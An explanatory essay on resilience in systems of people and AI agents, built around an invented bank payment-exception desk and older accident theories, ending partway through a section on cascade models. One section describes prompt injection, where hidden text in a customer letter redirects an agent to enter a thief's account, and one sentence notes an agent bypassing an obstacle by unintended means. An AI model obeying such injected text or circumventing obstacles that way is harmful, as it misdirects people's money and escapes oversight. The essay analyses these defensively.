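# Resilience in systems of people and AI: how failures spread and how design can contain them

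## What resilience means in a system of people and AI

Resilience is a system's ability to limit damage, keep its essential functions going and recover when something goes wrong, including in ways nobody anticipated. Engineers apply the idea to power grids, aircraft and computer networks. It now also matters in hospitals, banks and software companies, where people, conventional software and AI components act on one another's output. There, a mistake in one place may cause harm in another after passing undetected through several people and programs.

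A system of people and AI can fail without any single part breaking. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) gives the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. A language model presents the procedure as current, a technician accepts it, and the machine gets the wrong treatment. Neither the software nor the technician appears to have failed when each is examined separately.

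### The payment-exception desk

An invented example, a bank's payment-exception desk, can introduce most of the vocabulary. Payment exceptions are payments that the bank's ordinary software cannot complete, for instance because the name and the account number do not match. An AI agent (a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out a series of actions with software tools) reads the customer's letters and fills in a case record. A second agent uses the record to propose a correction. A clerk approves or rejects the proposal, and if it is approved, ordinary software sends the money. The two agents form a multi-agent system, which is a group of AI agents that pass messages or results to one another to complete a task.

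The usual definitions of failure, error and fault come from computer engineering. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues define a failure as an event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error.

Suppose the model behind the reading agent handles handwritten corrections badly. That weakness is a fault, and it stays dormant as long as customers type their letters. Then a customer crosses out one account number and writes another above it. The agent copies the crossed-out number into the record, and that wrong number is an error. If the clerk opens the letter and spots the mistake, the customer never hears of it. If the clerk approves and the software pays the wrong account, the result is a failure of the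 desk.

Identifying the fault takes some judgement, so Avižienis and colleagues call it the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause. One investigator might say the fault was the model's weakness with handwriting, while another might say it was the manager's decision to let an agent read handwriting at all.

Propagation is the passage of an error from one person or component to another that relies on its output. When the reading agent hands the proposing agent the wrong record, that failure becomes an external fault for the proposing agent, which may then work out a logical correction from the wrong number. Laprie's *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems* names the steps in this chain: activation turns a fault into an error, propagation turns the error into a failure, and causation makes that failure a fault for whoever depends on the service. The chain can continue beyond the desk, as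 when a firm whose money went astray pays its own staff late.

Avižienis and colleagues point out that many errors never get beyond the record. A later entry overwrites them, nobody uses the field that contains them, or some redundancy, intended or accidental, stops them. In a cascade, by contrast, each failure makes further failures more likely. For example, wrong payments lead to complaints, and complaints add new exceptions to a clerk's queue. If the queue doubles, the clerk has half as much time for each case.

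People's chance to intervene depends on coupling, which is how quickly and directly a change in one part of a system forces a change in another. If the money leaves within a second of the clerk approving a correction, the desk and the payment network are tightly coupled. If the software holds approved corrections until five o'clock, an error still follows the same path, but a colleague who notices something odd at three can stop it.

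A common-cause failure is the simultaneous failure of several parts because they share a weakness. Suppose the proposing agent rereads the original letter as a check, and each agent misreads one letter in a hundred. If their mistakes are independent, both misread the same letter once in 10,000. If both agents run on the same model and have trouble with the same handwriting, they may both misread as many as one in a hundred. The check would then catch no errors, and the agents' agreement would falsely reassure the clerk. For this reason, Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying component reliabilities unless there is evidence that the components fail independently.

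### Accident and manipulation

The crossed-out number was an accident, but a thief could cause the same kind of wrong record on purpose by sending a document that looks like an ordinary request but has hidden text instructing the agent to enter a different account. This is prompt injection, which means manipulating a language model through instructions in text that it reads as data. *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Mishra, Rao and colleagues, 2024) likewise distinguishes unintentional failures, which come from design flaws, incomplete testing or changed conditions, from intentional ones, in which an outsider exploits a vulnerability. Avižienis and colleagues classify an attack as a malicious external fault and say it usually needs a vulnerability, an internal fault that lets the external one do harm.

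The vulnerability in this case comes from how language models work. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a model predicts the next token (a small unit of text) from all the text before it, and that nothing inside the model enforces a boundary between the developer's instructions and a stranger's document. SQL injection, an older attack, inserts commands into a database through a form field. Programmers can prevent it by submitting input in a way that the database will never run as a command. David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have such a complete fix.

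The accident and the attack look the same to the clerk. Each produces a record with a genuine account number in the right field, so a program that checks whether the number is valid will pass both. An attacker can also deliberately keep the attack hidden. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) points out that users tend to see only an agent's final response, which may contain no trace of the harmful action the agent has just carried out.

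Accidental and deliberate failures differ in how often they happen and to whom. Accidental misreadings occur wherever the model is weak, and the bank can estimate how often from a sample of ordinary letters. A thief picks the case, tries several wordings and reuses the one that works. So the bank can't use that error rate to predict the rate under attack, and a year of good results without an attacker is little evidence of how the desk would do with one.

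### How AI components differ from older software

A silent failure is one that gives no error message or other immediate signal. (Avižienis and colleagues call this an "unsignaled" failure and reserve "silent" for a system that delivers nothing at all.) Older software can fail this way too, and some of its bugs go unnoticed for years, but many of its failures produce a crash, an error message or an empty field. A language model that cannot read a letter may return a fluent, well-formed answer anyway, and the next component may well build on it. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that an agent typically accepts another agent's flawed output as a valid premise, where a person might stop and question a dubious figure. They illustrate this with invented company stories and do not measure it, so it is better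 read as a hypothesis.

People do not always stop and question either. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026), a literature review without new data, describes how a growing volume of AI output can push people into passively approving it. A related term, automation bias, is the tendency to follow an automated system's suggestion, or to miss what the system fails to flag, despite evidence to the contrary.

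Unlike most older programs, AI agents often give different outputs for the same input. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task of two benchmarks, one for general assistance and one for customer service. Where providers allowed it, they switched off the deliberate randomness in the models' choice of words. They scored the consistency of outcomes on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds in four of five runs scores only 0.36. All the models scored low, including the newest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it every time. On the customer-service benchmark, the most common rule violation was a wrong charge or refund,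 an error in work similar to the payment desk's, though the newest models broke the rules much less often. Only 26 of that benchmark's tasks were usable, so the exact scores are less reliable than the overall pattern.

Because of this variation, the bank's agent may write a difficult letter correctly in one trial and still get the same letter wrong the next time. Mistakes are also hard to reconstruct, since the agent may get the letter right when an investigator reruns the task.

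Ability also varies between tasks. Reid and colleagues describe a "spiky" profile, in which a model does expert work on one task and fails at a related task that a person would find easier. Unlike variation between runs, this kind of weakness persists however often the model tries the task. Rabanser and colleagues found similar unevenness in how agents respond to disruptions. Most models coped well when the researchers made software tools time out or return errors, but many did worse when the researchers only reworded the instructions. A clerk who has watched the agent make sense of a long legal letter will naturally expect it to manage a short note, but that inference is less reliable for an agent than for a human colleague.

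Finally, many organisations can use the same model. Common-cause failure is not new to banks, which have long shared operating systems and suppliers, but a single language model may read the letters, propose the corrections and answer the complaints at this bank and at its competitors. Reid and colleagues call the resulting danger "monoculture collapse", and note that even different models share training data and design. The extent to which different models make the same errors has to be measured. An update also reaches every user of a model, and Pan and colleagues stress that evidence about the earlier configuration may then no longer hold.

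### Reliability, robustness and resilience

Avižienis and colleagues define reliability as the continuity of correct service. Pan and colleagues add that a claim of reliability is meaningful only with a definition of failure, stated operating conditions and evidence. For the payment desk, such a claim might be that it will send at most one payment in 10,000 to the wrong account over the next three months, provided the letters are in English and the desk handles no more than 3,000 cases a week.

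Robustness is the ability to keep working under disturbances that the designers anticipated. The bank would list these disturbances (blurred photographs, a reworded form, a database that times out, hidden instructions of known types) and test whether the desk still corrects payments properly under each one.

Resilience requires preparations that do not depend on the list. For example, the supplier might update the model overnight, and the next morning the reading agent might start swapping payer and payee on one insurer's forms, an error nobody wrote a test for. The harm then depends on how soon someone notices, how many payments have left by then, and whether the bank can get them back. It also depends on whether the desk can shed functions in stages, which engineers call graceful degradation. In this case, clerks would take over that insurer's forms while the agents carry on with the rest.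 If the bank has to withdraw the agents altogether, it needs a fallback, which is a reduced or manual way of working, and clerks who still know how to do the urgent cases by hand.

Not all authors draw these distinctions in the same way. Rabanser and colleagues treat robustness as one part of reliability. Mishra and colleagues divide the subject by time, so that reliability means preventing failures before deployment and resilience means recovering from them afterwards. This division is useful for assigning work, but it can mislead, because recovery has to be planned before a failure happens. For example, a bank that waits until the morning of the bad update to start thinking about manual processing is too late.

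A payment desk can also look reliable while it becomes less resilient. Avižienis and colleagues observe that a system that automatically compensates for errors may hide a gradual and eventually fatal loss of its protective redundancy. At the payment desk, the compensating part may be a conscientious clerk who corrects the reading agent's mistakes every day and reports none of them. The desk's figures stay excellent while the agent gets worse, and the decline shows only when the clerk goes on holiday.

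### What each kind of evidence can show

Theories of how accidents arise help an analyst see which paths to harm are possible, including ones that no one has yet observed. A mathematical model can also show whether an error will die out or spread under stated assumptions. The bank cannot learn from either how often its own desk will err, and a sufficiently flexible theory can explain almost any accident after it has happened.

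Experiments are the best way to establish causes, because the researcher changes one thing and holds the rest still. They are weaker at measuring how often failures happen. Reid and colleagues note that simulations tend to leave out long interactions, messy inputs and the full set of tools, among other things. They suggest multiplying a failure rate from simulation by a safety factor, whose size remains a matter of judgement. Rare failures are especially hard to measure. If the desk makes no mistakes in 1,000 independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about three in 1,000 (at the usual 95% confidence), which would mean nine wrong payments a week if it handles 3,000 cases.

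Records of systems in use can provide real failure rates if they include exposure, meaning how much work the system did. Pan and colleagues studied 479 occasions between 2017 and 2019 when the test cars of four companies in California dropped out of autonomous mode. Ranking the companies by number of events gave a different order from ranking them by events per mile. Waymo's rate seemed to fall by about 2% a month, but the events were more scattered than a simple random model assumes, and once the analysts allowed for this, they could not distinguish the fall from no change. Field records also contain only the failures that somebody noticed, which is a serious gap where failures are silent.

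Accident reports come closest to recording the full sequence of events, including what the clerk could see on the screen, how long the queue was, and which warning went to the wrong person. But investigators know the outcome, and a clue that seems obvious afterwards may have been one of fifty on the day. They also don't write reports on the occasions when the same mistake did no harm. Pan and colleagues therefore use incident narratives to classify causes and do not calculate failure rates from them.

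## Theories of how accidents arise in complex systems

Investigators usually explain an accident as a chain of events. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of a tank explosion. Moisture gets into the tank, the metal corrodes and weakens, the tank bursts under pressure, and the fragments injure someone. Investigators can then look for a remedy at each link, such as a coating against the moisture or a screen against the fragments. This approach works well for simple machinery but less well once people and software make decisions, because the investigator then has to choose which events to include and how to connect them.

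That choice can matter a great deal. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, Leveson gives the example of an airliner that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The crew asked to fly an approach named after a radio beacon called Rozo. The pilot typed the letter R into the flight computer, which selected a different beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains. Nobody disputes that the pilot typed R or that the aircraft turned, but Leveson lists seven explanations of how the first led to the second. For example, the pilot did not verify the new course, the chart and the computer used different identifiers for the same beacon, the airline had not warned its crews about duplicate names, and no worldwide standard covered navigation databases. Each explanation is complete on its own and calls for a different repair. Theories of accidents differ mainly in where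 they lead investigators to look, and so in what they lead designers to change.

### Normal accidents

Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He held that systems are prone to accidents when they combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, components can affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see or understand, so the small failures that occur in any large system can combine unexpectedly. If the system is also tightly coupled, the effects spread before the operators have worked out what is happening. Perrow (2012), in *Getting to Catastrophe*, strictly defines a normal accident as one in which everyone tries very hard to play safe, but the interaction of two or more failures brings the system down. "Normal" here means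 that such accidents follow from how the system is built, not that they are frequent.

The bank's payment desk could be interactively complex but loosely coupled. Suppose the reading agent copies a customer's remark about a different account into a comments field, and the proposing agent treats the remark as a correction. The desk is complex because no designer planned that interaction, but holding the money until five o'clock would keep the coupling loose.

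Perrow advised designers to build systems in modules, so that a failure in one does not spread to the rest and engineers can test each one separately. He distrusted added safeguards, citing cases such as the Fermi reactor in Michigan, where in 1966 a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and stopped the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Collins, in *Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents*, writes that Perrow wanted designers to concentrate on limiting the catastrophe that a failure can cause. Perrow thought society should ban systems whose possible catastrophe is too large, such as nuclear weapons and nuclear power.

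The theory's main weakness is that it is hard to tell which accidents support it. MIT Technology Review's *Normal Accidents* (2000) said that Bhopal, Chernobyl, Challenger and the Exxon Valdez had "borne out perfectly" Perrow's warnings. But Perrow wrote in 2012 that Bhopal, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez were not normal accidents, because the managers had not played it safe. Complexity and coupling had contributed to those disasters but had not caused them. In 1984 he had expected a major nuclear accident within ten years, and Chernobyl happened two years later, but by his own definition it does not confirm his mechanism. Investigators of large accidents nearly always find some negligence, so a theory that excludes accidents caused by negligent management has few left to explain.

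### The dispute over high-reliability organisations

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Karl Weick and others studied organisations that did dangerous work with few accidents, including two aircraft carriers, US air traffic control, electricity grid operators and fire-fighting teams. They called these high-reliability organisations and credited their record to four features. Everyone in the organisation agrees that safety matters as much as performance. Junior staff may act on their own authority within a clear chain of command, so even the lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier can abort a landing. People learn from near misses and imagined accidents as well as from real ones. The organisation also duplicates equipment and staff. If this explanation is right, training and organisation can offset the dangers that Perrow thought no effort could remove.

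In reply, *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that these systems were neither very complex nor tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors, limit the handovers between them, and keep aircraft far enough apart that a controller can correct a mistake in time. A carrier crew in peacetime can delay or divert a landing. La Porte and his co-author Paula Consolini themselves wrote that people in these organisations know almost everything technical about their work. Space Shuttle engineers lacked that knowledge. The Shuttle had just over 4,000 components in its most critical categories, and NASA flew it with over 3,000 waivers in force for problems it had not fully resolved.

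This is a strong reply, though the paper goes on to recommend Leveson's own rival theory. The reply also partly supports the opposing view, because the space between two aircraft exists only while controllers maintain it. If an organisation can create slack in this way and maintain it under pressure, then organisation does offset coupling, at least where the work allows some delay. The examples of carriers and control rooms cannot show that good habits are enough where nobody can build in slack.

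The two schools also disagree about redundancy. Roberts saw duplicate equipment and staff as protection, while Perrow thought they added complexity and encouraged people to take more risks. Each is right about a different kind of failure. A spare pump helps when pumps break separately and at random. But a Lockheed airliner out of Miami lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the seals off every newly installed oil plug. Redundancy can also cause faults. NASA once tested an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software, and Leveson reports that every software problem in the flight tests came from the program that managed the redundancy, while the simpler control software worked perfectly.

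A bank that adds a third agent to check the other two faces the same trade-off. The checker will catch some errors, but it will also stall some good payments, and the clerk may read less carefully because the checker is there. Neither school can predict which effect will be larger. The bank can find out by counting the wrong payments that get past the clerk with the checker switched on and off.

Testing the general claims is much harder. Roberts proposed counting how many times an organisation could have failed catastrophically but did not, and calling it highly reliable if the answer was in the tens of thousands. Dulac and colleagues object that almost any organisation still in business would pass, and that the proper measure is accidents per unit of activity, on which aircraft carrier landings do rather badly. Tests of Perrow's theory are open to hindsight bias when an analyst rates a system's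 complexity after an accident. In a fair test, independent raters would score many systems for complexity and coupling beforehand, record how each organisation works, and then count accidents relative to exposure for years. Case studies chosen because a disaster did or did not happen cannot replace such a test.

### Layers of defence

James Reason, a British psychologist, offered the best-known picture of how an error gets past an organisation's defences. He compared the defences to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes. Some holes are active failures, slips by the people doing the work. Others are latent conditions, weaknesses that designers and managers introduced long before. An accident happens when the holes line up. On the payment desk, the slices might be the format check, the proposing agent, the clerk and the five o'clock hold. Reason advised using several different layers and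 looking for the latent conditions behind a slip, such as a screen that hides the original letter, before blaming the clerk.

The Swiss cheese picture does not show whether the holes are independent. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, a comparison of AI development with earlier disasters, criticise it for assuming that failure is random. Suppose an automatic check misses one wrong record in ten, and a clerk working alone also misses one in ten. If their misses are independent, one wrong record in a hundred leads to a wrong payment. But if the clerk relaxes on seeing the check's green tick and misses half of what it lets through, the rate is one in twenty. Testing each layer separately would not reveal the difference. The criticism is partly of how people use the picture, since Reason described holes that open, close and move, and blamed managers for many of them.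 Still, the picture does not explain what makes the holes grow.

### Drift towards the boundary of safe operation

In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen pictures work as movement within a space that has three boundaries. Crossing the first bankrupts the organisation, crossing the second makes the workload unacceptable, and crossing the third makes the work unsafe. Managers push the work away from bankruptcy, and workers push it away from overload. People also vary how they do their jobs from day to day, which Rasmussen compares to the random jostling of gas molecules. Under those two pressures, this variation will very likely carry the work towards the safety boundary.

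Layers of defence make that last boundary hard to see. Skipping a check has no visible effect as long as the other checks hold, so people keep skipping it. How much one person can safely skip depends on what people in other departments are skipping. Rasmussen explained the capsizing of the ferry at Zeebrugge this way. People responsible for the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo, the passengers and the timetable had each economised in their own area, and none of them could see the whole. He argued that if the act that triggered the accident had not happened, something else would very likely have triggered it later.

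At the bank, a clerk might begin by opening every letter. After three months without a complaint, the manager raises the target, and the clerk opens only the letters that the reading agent marks as doubtful. Another team tells the agent to mark fewer letters, because too many marks slow the desk down and the team believes the clerk still reads everything. Both decisions are sensible given what each team knows, but together they mean that nobody looks at the letter with the crossed-out number.

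Rasmussen doubted the usual remedies because people tend to use up a wider safety margin, as he thought they had with radar and anti-lock brakes, and a safety campaign works only while somebody keeps it going. He thought it was more promising to make the boundary of safe operation visible and let people practise near it. The bank could add a few letters with known errors to the queue each week and show the clerk how many got through.

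Rasmussen's theory predicts which way a system will move but not how fast, and he says that each type of hazard needs its own analysis. It is also hard for an observer to tell a dangerous shortcut from a sensible one. Rasmussen notes that nuclear plant operators modify their instructions for good reasons, and that civil servants can stage a strike by following theirs to the letter.

### Accidents as inadequate control

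Leveson, an engineer at MIT, built on Rasmussen's idea that safety is a problem of control. Her model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats an accident as a failure to enforce limits on how the parts of a system behave and interact. In STAMP, a controller is any person or program that issues commands, called control actions, and receives feedback on their effect. Each controller has a process model, which is its picture of the state of whatever it controls. Thomas (2013) writes in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* that accidents often occur when this picture is wrong.

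Accidents can happen without any component failing. Leveson and Thomas describe rental cars in Washington state with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. When the cars travelled by ferry, the ferry's motion set off the device, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. In another case, a Navy pilot on a planned test aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. Apparently nobody knew that the software would substitute a different missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood in the way of the dummy, so the software, working as designed, fired a live one. An AI agent can do harm in the same way if it gets around an obstacle and completes the task by a means the user never intended.

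The advice to designers is to state the limits first, then decide who or what enforces each one and using what feedback. Dulac and colleagues rank removing a hazard or loosening coupling above adding protective devices and redundancy, which they consider among the least effective and most expensive measures.

The method's drawback is the effort it takes. Psych Safety's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* points out that the analyst must model an entire control structure, and that the engineering formalism is hard to combine with accounts of culture and power. The evidence for the method comes largely from people who teach it. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison with older hazard analyses, their method found all the same scenarios and many more, at lower cost. Finding more scenarios is useful, but it does not show that the method's users have fewer accidents.

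### A hazard analysis of the payment desk

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) turns Leveson's model into a four-step procedure: define the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, find the control actions that could be unsafe, and work out how each could come about.

An analysis of the payment desk needs only two losses: money goes to someone the customer did not name, or a payment arrives too late to be useful. The corresponding hazards are an approved correction with a wrong account number and a valid correction that stays in the queue past its due time. The analysis has to include the second loss because a desk could avoid the first by never approving anything.

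In the control structure, the manager sets the clerk's targets and can suspend the agents. The clerk approves or rejects each correction. The payment software holds approved corrections until five o'clock and then sends the money. Letters, records and proposals travel in the other direction, as feedback about what the customer wants. Proposals are formally only advice, but they work as commands if the clerk approves nearly all of them.

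Analysts using STPA check whether each control action could be unsafe if it is not given, if it is given, if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or if it stops too soon or lasts too long.

| Control action | Not given | Given | Wrong time or order | Stops too soon or lasts too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk approves a correction | A valid rent payment misses its date | The record has the crossed-out number and the money goes astray | Approval comes before the customer's second letter, which cancels the first | Standing approval for one insurer's forms continues after the form has changed |
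| Clerk rejects a correction | A wrong proposal stays open and a colleague approves it | A valid payment goes back to the start of the queue | Rejection comes after the money has left | The proposing agent files the case again and the rejection disappears |
| Software holds the money | Nobody has time to notice a mistake | A payment due at noon waits until five | The hold starts after the transfer | The hold ends while a clerk's query is still open, or runs over a weekend |
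| Manager suspends the agents | Misread forms keep arriving | Clerks cannot keep up by hand and payments are late | Suspension follows a full day of wrong payments | The agents return before anyone has tested the repair, or stay off until the backlog does its own harm |

The last step is to ask why a competent clerk would approve the crossed-out number. The most likely reason is a wrong process model. The record shows one clean account number, so the clerk does not know that the letter contained two. The clerk might also have doubts but no time to follow them up because of the manager's target. If the clerk does reject the correction, the agent may file it again and a colleague may approve it. Even a correct decision can turn out wrong if the payee closes the account before five.

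These scenarios show what feedback the clerk lacks. The screen does not show a picture of the letter, whether the agent was reading handwriting or had a second candidate for the number, or whether the customer has paid this account before. No one tells the clerk that the supplier updated the model last night, or which of last month's approvals ended in a complaint. A clerk who never hears about the complaints can keep making mistakes for years while growing more confident.

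Prompt injection also looks different in this structure. The designer drew the customer's letter as feedback. A thief's hidden text turns the letter into a source of commands, so the reading agent now has a second controller that appears nowhere on the diagram. Since nothing inside a language model reliably separates the two, the limits have to hold whatever the agent reads. The analysis leads to constraints such as these:

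- The payment software must not release a correction until the clerk has typed the account number from a picture of the letter and it matches the record.
- Money for an account that is new to the customer must wait until five o'clock, and if it is due earlier, a second clerk must read the letter.
- A rejected case must stay closed until a person reopens it.
- Neither agent may have permission to approve a correction, send money or shorten a hold.
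- The manager must be able to suspend the agents for one type of form, and must not restore them until they have passed a test on that form.
- Each clerk must learn which of the payments they approved came back or led to a complaint.

The typing rule, a constraint derived using STPA, catches both the accident and the attack, because a clerk who looks at the picture sees the number above the crossing-out and does not see the thief's hidden text. At 3,000 cases a week and 20 seconds a case, typing takes about 17 hours of work a week. Rasmussen's theory suggests that this pressure will lead clerks to copy the number from the record instead of the letter, a risk that STPA did not reveal here. The screen should therefore hide the record's number until the clerk has typed one.

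The method does not estimate how often any of this will happen, and its results include only the scenarios the analyst can imagine. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) offers a more formal way to build scenarios, because newcomers may get stuck and reviewers need a way to find gaps. In *STPA Scenarios New Approach* (2024), Thomas also advises training and practice with a qualified instructor. Analysts already use the method on comparable systems. A report in the collection of MIT PSAS, a research group on systems safety, examines software that supports clinical decisions at the US Department of Veterans Affairs and recommends new oversight roles and better coordination with vendors. How these recommendations would affect patients is a separate question.

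### Resilience engineering

Erik Hollnagel, a Danish psychologist, and David Woods, an American engineer who studies how people work with automation, started by studying work that goes right, because a list of hazards made in advance can miss some. Hollnagel calls the older effort to prevent failures Safety-I. His alternative, Safety-II, is to study how people succeed when conditions keep changing. They succeed by adjusting what they do, and the same adjustments occasionally lead to accidents. Hollnagel asks whether an organisation can respond to events, monitor developments, learn from experience and anticipate what may come.

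Woods adds that every person, team or program has a finite capacity to adapt. Graceful extensibility is the ability to stretch further when a surprise pushes a system past the conditions it was prepared for. Its opposite is brittleness, a sudden collapse when the system is pushed past those conditions. For example, after a bad model update, the desk's clerks might take over one insurer's forms, which would be graceful degradation. It would be graceful extensibility if three people from the complaints team, who already have the training and the access rights, also stepped in before the extra work overwhelmed the clerks.

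Designers who follow this advice keep some capacity spare, watch how close people are to their limits, and let them call for help early. These measures look wasteful when nothing goes wrong, and the pressures Rasmussen described will erode them first. Resilience is also easier to recognise afterwards than to measure beforehand. Dulac and colleagues would call an operator who breaks a procedure and averts an accident unreliable but safe. If the same improvisation fails, the operator gets the blame. At Three Mile Island, the operators contributed to the accident by following the instructions from their training. The theory explains why people need room to adjust, but it offers no reliable way to tell a good adjustment from a bad one while it is happening.

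Leveson's *Safety III* (2020) discusses Hollnagel's Safety-II and Reason's Swiss cheese model alongside her own control structures. The bank has little need to choose among them for the payment desk, because the constraints on the desk deal with errors the bank can foresee and the three extra people are there for errors it can't.

### Lessons that AI developers have not learned

Kroll and colleagues identify six lessons from earlier disasters that AI developers have yet to learn. Organisations underestimate risk, reward growth over caution, constantly rush, and discourage people from reporting bad news. Organisations also conclude that a system is safe because its components are, and push responsibility onto operators and users.

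Kroll and colleagues argue that a model's scores on benchmarks for bias or harmful output are necessary but describe only one component of a system. Developers nonetheless report these scores as though they measured the safety of whatever someone later builds with the model. In one of Kroll and colleagues' examples, a model allocated extra care to high-risk patients, using past healthcare costs as a measure of illness. It underestimated the needs of Black patients in the United States because they had cost less to treat for the same conditions. The developers had been worried about bias but did not see that their choice of measure produced it.

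Responsibility moves downwards when a company puts a "human in the loop" without giving that person the means to intervene. If a medical chatbot recommends a harmful combination of drugs, the nurse who failed to catch it takes the blame. The bank's clerk is in the same position as long as the screen does not show the letter. As an example of how organizations handle bad news, Kroll and colleagues cite Silicon Valley Bank, where an internal stress test showed the bank was vulnerable to rising interest rates. The risk department responded by changing its model's assumptions. About two and a half years later, losses on bonds set off the run that destroyed the bank.

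Kroll and colleagues are also sceptical of easy remedies. An appointed devil's advocate has little effect if colleagues regard the dissent as a formality, and they say research is still needed on whether documenting a model reduces risk. Their best positive example comes from the technology industry. Teams that run large websites agree on an error budget, which is the amount of downtime a service can have before new launches must wait. This works because managers commit to the rule before any dispute arises and face consequences for overriding it. However, the company also has its own incentive to limit downtime, because downtime costs it money. Where the harm falls on outsiders, Kroll and colleagues expect that regulation or outside pressure will have to supply the incentive.

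The argument rests on well-known cases chosen to illustrate it, and the paper does not count how many organisations had the same faults without a disaster. Chernobyl, for example, has been used to support several different explanations. Kroll and colleagues use it to illustrate rushed work, safe components in an unsafe system, and blame pushed onto operators. Rasmussen counted it as a case of drift under competitive pressure. The publisher's summary of Perrow's *Normal Accidents* cites it as an accident that a test of a new safety system helped cause, and Perrow later attributed it to management. Most of these explanations may be true at once, but then the accident is not evidence for one theory over another.

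Kroll and colleagues also dismiss concern about risk "from AI" itself and about hypothetical future systems as a distraction from how components interact in real settings. That conclusion does not follow from their evidence. If accidents depend on interactions, a component with new abilities can introduce interactions that occurred in no earlier disaster.

### How well the theories fit AI components

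In *The Missing Variable*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025) examine whether older accident theories apply to systems that include AI. They take five attributes of systems that combine people and technology (interdependence, complexity, emergence, non-linearity and adaptability) and find all five in systems where AI supports a human operator. That justifies trying the older theories, but the attributes are so broad that most workplaces would have them too.

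Flehmig and colleagues' more useful observation is that the standard risk formula has no term for operator training or organisational culture. It lists only accident scenarios, with the likelihood and consequences of each. They discuss an AI system that warns a control room if leaking hydrogen will reach a flammable concentration within 200 seconds. Adding a monitor for the AI lowers the calculated risk, even if nobody has trained the operators to use it. Flehmig and colleagues propose a correction factor between 0 and 2, below 1 where people, technology and organisation fit together well and above 1 where they do not. The factor addresses a real gap in the formula, but they apply it only qualitatively, and there are no numerical values for it yet. If it is meant as a multiplier, they also give no reason why the worst organisation should merely double the risk.

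Perrow's concept of complexity applies easily to AI agents, and may even understate the problem. In a chemical plant, pipes and wires limit which parts can affect each other. Agents that exchange free text have no such limit, since any sentence in any document may change what the next agent does. Perrow's remedy of separate modules is harder to apply. Two agents are not separate modules in his sense if one can pass the other arbitrary instructions, or if both run on the same model. The interface between them has to be narrower, such as a form with one field for an account number and none for comments.

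Rasmussen's drift describes the people around an AI component better than the component itself. A language model does not get tired or look for shortcuts to finish early, and past successes do not make it careless unless someone retrains it or gives it a memory. A bank's clerks and managers change gradually, but the model tends to change all at once, when the supplier updates it. A bank that watches only for slow decline could miss that change.

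Leveson's theory needs the largest adjustment. It grew out of accidents in which the software did what its programmers intended but the intention was wrong, so Dulac and colleagues treat the reliability of software components as a minor issue for safety. Language models do not fit this description, because their results vary from run to run. A system of agents can therefore have accidents both from sound components that interact badly and from components that fail unpredictably. Engineers can read a conventional controller's code to find out what it will do in a given state, but they can only sample a language model's behaviour. This is a good reason to enforce safety constraints in ordinary software outside the model.

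Resilience engineering depends on components that can improvise. AI agents can do this to some extent, for instance when a software tool stops responding. But a clerk who improvises usually knows things that no procedure mentions, such as that a customer's widow should not receive a letter addressed to him. An agent has only the information that its training and instructions supply, and it may improvise just as fluently when that information lacks an essential fact.

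## Mathematical models of how failures spread

Researchers use network models to calculate whether an error will spread or die out, which accident theories give no way to do. A network model consists of nodes (people, programs or organisations), links between nodes that affect each other, and a rule for when a node fails. Two models of the same bank can lead to opposite advice if one rule has clerks respond to the number of colleagues who are wrong and the other has them respond to the proportion.

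### Threshold cascades

The rule based on proportions comes from Duncan Watts's 2002 model of fads and rumours. *Cascades on a class of clustered random networks* (2010) gives its basic form. Each node has a fixed threshold, becomes active when the fraction of its neighbours that are active exceeds that threshold, and then stays active. A node can represent a person who believes a rumour, a company that fails or a clerk who picks up a bad habit.

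Suppose every clerk stops opening customers' letters once more than 18% of their close colleagues have stopped. A clerk with five close colleagues stops as soon as one of them does, because one in five is 20%. A clerk with six keeps opening letters after one colleague stops, because one in six is about 17%. Having more close colleagues therefore gives the habit more routes to spread but reduces each colleague's influence.

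*Single-Seed Cascades on Clustered Networks* (2015) defines a global cascade as one that reaches a nonzero fraction of the network however large the network becomes. A clerk who adopts the habit from a single colleague can pass it on to all of their other contacts. One clerk can start a global cascade if each clerk who adopts the habit this way leads, on average, to more than one other who also needs only a single colleague to adopt it. In a large network with random links and thresholds of 18%, this happens only when the average number of contacts is between about 1 and 5.8. Below that range the network is in fragments, and above it too many clerks have six or more contacts, so a single colleague makes up less than 18% of them.

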